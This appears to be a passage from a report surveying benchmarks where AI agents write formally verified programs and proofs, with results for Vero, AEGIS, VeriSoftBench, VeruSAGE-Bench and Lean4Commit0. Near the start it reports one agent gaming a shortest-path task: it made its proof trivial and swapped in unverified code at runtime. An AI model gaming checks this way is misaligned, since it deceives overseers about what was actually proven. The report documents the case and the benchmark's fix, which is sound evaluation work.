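Choosing a different program is sometimes good practice rather than a way to avoid work. In two other repositories, agents replaced a handwritten sorting function with the one in Lean's standard library, which comes with proofs that its output is sorted. A human programmer would normally do the same.

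While the team was developing the benchmark, one agent had to write a function that finds the cost of the shortest path. It defined the result as "the correct answer, if one exists", which made the proof trivial, then used a Lean command to run a real shortest-path algorithm in place of that definition. The program gave the same outputs as the reference on 20,440 test graphs, but the proof did not cover the code that ran. Vero now rejects programs that use this command.

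### Statements that AEGIS leaves unresolved

Agents also fail to prove many statements about single functions in programs they did not write. Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 statements from AEGIS, their collection of translated Rust programs. EasyProver proved 1,054 of them and left 943 unresolved after 30 minutes on each.

The team had already removed the statements written to be false, so most of the 943 are probably true. The 52.7% proof rate is therefore a fair measure of EasyProver's performance under this time limit.

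EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, but only 31.0% of those categorized as explicit contracts.

One unresolved statement is about a merge sort program, which sorts short stretches of an array and repeatedly merges them into longer ones. The statement is only that the program finishes without an error for any array of 1 to 50,000 numbers, not that the result is sorted.

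This is almost certainly true. The program could fail if it read past the end of the array or if a sum overflowed a machine integer. The largest sum adds an array position, at most 49,999, to twice the length of the current stretches. That length is a power of two below 50,000, so it is at most 32,768. The sum is therefore at most 115,535, which fits easily even in a 32-bit integer.

The formal proof is longer because the Rust program has eight loops and the Lean translation makes every possible failure explicit. The proof has to track several positions through three merging loops and show that each position stays within its part of the array and that every change to an array preserves its length. The outer loop also needs a separate termination argument, because its counter doubles instead of increasing by one.

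EasyProver did prove a similar statement about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of an array separately. That program has six loops in 67 lines of Rust, and the proof that it finishes with an output of the right length took 336 lines. The merge sort statement looks like a somewhat longer version of the same task, and a longer time limit might have been enough to prove it.

Other evidence also suggests that time was a factor. When Serbanuta and colleagues had every VeriContest problem proved in Lean, the slowest proof took 70 minutes, so AEGIS's limit would have cut it off. But VeriContest contains only problems that someone had already proved, so this doesn't guarantee that all 943 statements can be proved.

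### Other tests based on larger software

Two benchmarks take proof tasks from existing verified software. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects theorems from Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and programming languages. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from Rust systems verified in Verus, which include an operating system, a storage system and a memory allocator, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). Li and colleagues introduced a third benchmark, Lean4Commit0, along with P³, their method for planning a program and its proof together. Lean4Commit0 is closer to Vero because the agent also writes the code, but like the other two benchmarks, it supplies the specifications.

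| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent writes | Best result on the full set | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSoftBench | 500 theorems from 23 projects | Proofs | 41.0%, Gemini 3 Pro | 100 of 100 on an easier subset, Claude Opus 5 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 proof tasks | Proofs | 94%, Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 libraries | Code and proofs | 22.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 | – |

#### VeriSoftBench

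On average, a theorem in VeriSoftBench relies directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its own project, compared with three in VERINA. Models can't have learned most of these definitions from Lean's widely used mathematical library, because they exist only in one project.

In the original test, models had eight attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the theorems when the prompt contained only the definitions and lemmas that the original proof needed, and 34.8% when it contained as much of the whole project as would fit. As in Vero, theorems with longer dependency chains were harder. Even with the relevant material supplied, Gemini's success rate fell from 38.0% for chains of one to three dependencies to 21.1% for chains of seven or more.

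By October 2026, agents had solved an easier version of part of the benchmark, in which they are given the statements of earlier lemmas from the same file. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested several agents on 100 of the theorems in this form. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 proved all 100, for a total of $135. Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 of the theorems with the lemmas and 41 without them.

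Opus 5 scored 89 under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's standard axioms. A proof can break this rule through no fault of the agent, because some lemmas in the original projects rely on skipped proofs or compiled code. The 41.0% is out of date, but there is no newer figure to replace it because Lwin did not test the other 400 theorems.

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much supplied lemmas help. Without the human-written supporting theorems for VeriSoftBench tasks, three models solved 56.3% of the tasks on average. With a library of lemmas that the paper's system had built automatically from proofs of other tasks, the average rose to 77.0%. One of the models, GLM 5.2, solved 81.0% with this library and 84.0% with the original theorems. A shared library can therefore replace most of the help that the human-written theorems gave, but an agent starting on a Vero repository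 has to build its own.

#### VeruSAGE-Bench

Claude Opus 4.5's 94% success rate leaves little room for newer models to improve. The rate ranged from 83% to 100% across projects. Tasks cost $33 on average in the project with the lowest rate, compared with about $2 in the easiest project.

Here too, the tasks are harder without supplied lemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% of the ordinary tasks but 57% of those without lemmas. On small programs based on HumanEval, it solved 92% of the ordinary tasks and 74% of those without lemmas.

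The main test in *SeVerus* (Silva et al.) takes a theorem from a real Verus project and removes more of its supporting lemmas at each level, until the agent has to rebuild the entire proof. GPT-6 Sol reached the final level for 52 of 60 theorems but reliably solved only 35% of all levels. The two figures differ partly because some theorems have far more levels than others.

The safety proof for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same data consistent on several servers, is an extreme case. Every level from 112 to 223 includes the same three lemmas, all of which need induction. An agent that can't prove those lemmas fails all 112 levels for the same reason, so the share of levels solved overstates how many separate things it can't do.

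#### Lean4Commit0

Lean4Commit0 has 511 functions and 519 theorems from 108 open-source libraries, or about five of each per library. One task comes from a Python tool that stores settings at several levels of priority. The agent has to write the functions that save and look up a setting. It also has to prove, for example, that if a setting is saved at a low level and then at a higher one, a lookup returns the value from the higher level. That theorem depends on how the two functions work together.

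To get credit, an agent has to complete a whole library and use a suitable algorithm, within limits of $30 and three hours. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 24 of the 108 libraries with P³, and 19 when it wrote the program first and the proof afterwards. It completed only 15 when it planned just the program in advance. Functions that seem reasonable separately can be hard to connect in a proof.

These low scores are surprising next to Vero's, because each Vero repository has about thirteen times as many specifications. GPT-5.5 completed at most 18.5% of the libraries in Lean4Commit0 but 63% of Vero's repositories at xhigh effort. At medium effort it completed only 5% of Vero's, so a difference in effort could explain much of the gap. Faulty specifications could also explain some of it. Li and colleagues checked their specifications by running the original libraries on test inputs and by having a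 language model review them. These checks could miss a specification that no program satisfies on every input.

### Tasks that benchmarks rarely include

Vero identifies concurrent and temporal protocols as the main kind of software missing from its benchmark, because their existing formal versions don't fit into a Lean project of moderate size. VeriContest also excludes concurrency tasks, so neither benchmark shows whether agents can complete these tasks.

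A temporal property is about how a system behaves over time. Suppose several servers share a lock that only one of them may hold. Two useful properties are:

- at most one server holds the lock at any moment;
- every server that asks for the lock eventually gets it.

The first is a safety property, and a proof can use an invariant that holds after every step. The second is a liveness property, and no finite sequence of steps can disprove it, because the waiting server might still get the lock later. Its proof has to show that the system keeps making progress, and usually has to assume fairness, for example that every server keeps getting a chance to run. A postcondition that relates one input to one output can't express a liveness property like this.

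The evidence about agents' abilities in this area mostly concerns proofs about existing code. VeriStruct, the system for verifying Rust modules, used a model that is now well over a year old and succeeded on small modules that involve concurrency. The Raft lemmas in *SeVerus* are about the safety of a protocol that runs on several servers. *VerusWeave* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent Verus programs. None of this work requires an agent to produce a concurrent program, with its own specification and proof, from an informal description.

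These benchmarks also leave out writing the specifications for a whole repository. Agents often missed requirements when they wrote specifications for real software issues, and a repository has many more requirements. The Vero paper also suggests testing maintenance, in which a program changes and the agent has to update the proofs.

Agents have produced large proofs outside these benchmarks, at least with some help. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to complete both tasks in the software-verification part of Lean Eval, a set of larger Lean projects. One task was to write and verify a procedure that removes "there exists" and "for all" from statements about real numbers. For example, "there is a number x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. The solution was about 1,500 lines long.

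The other task was to prove several properties of the calculus of constructions, a formal language related to the one behind Lean, including that every computation in it ends. The finished proof has 233 files and about 28,600 lines, more than four times as many as GPT-5.5's largest proof in Vero. A person restarted the work after technical problems and gave strategic advice, so the proof isn't evidence that the agent could have finished alone. Neither project involves concurrency.
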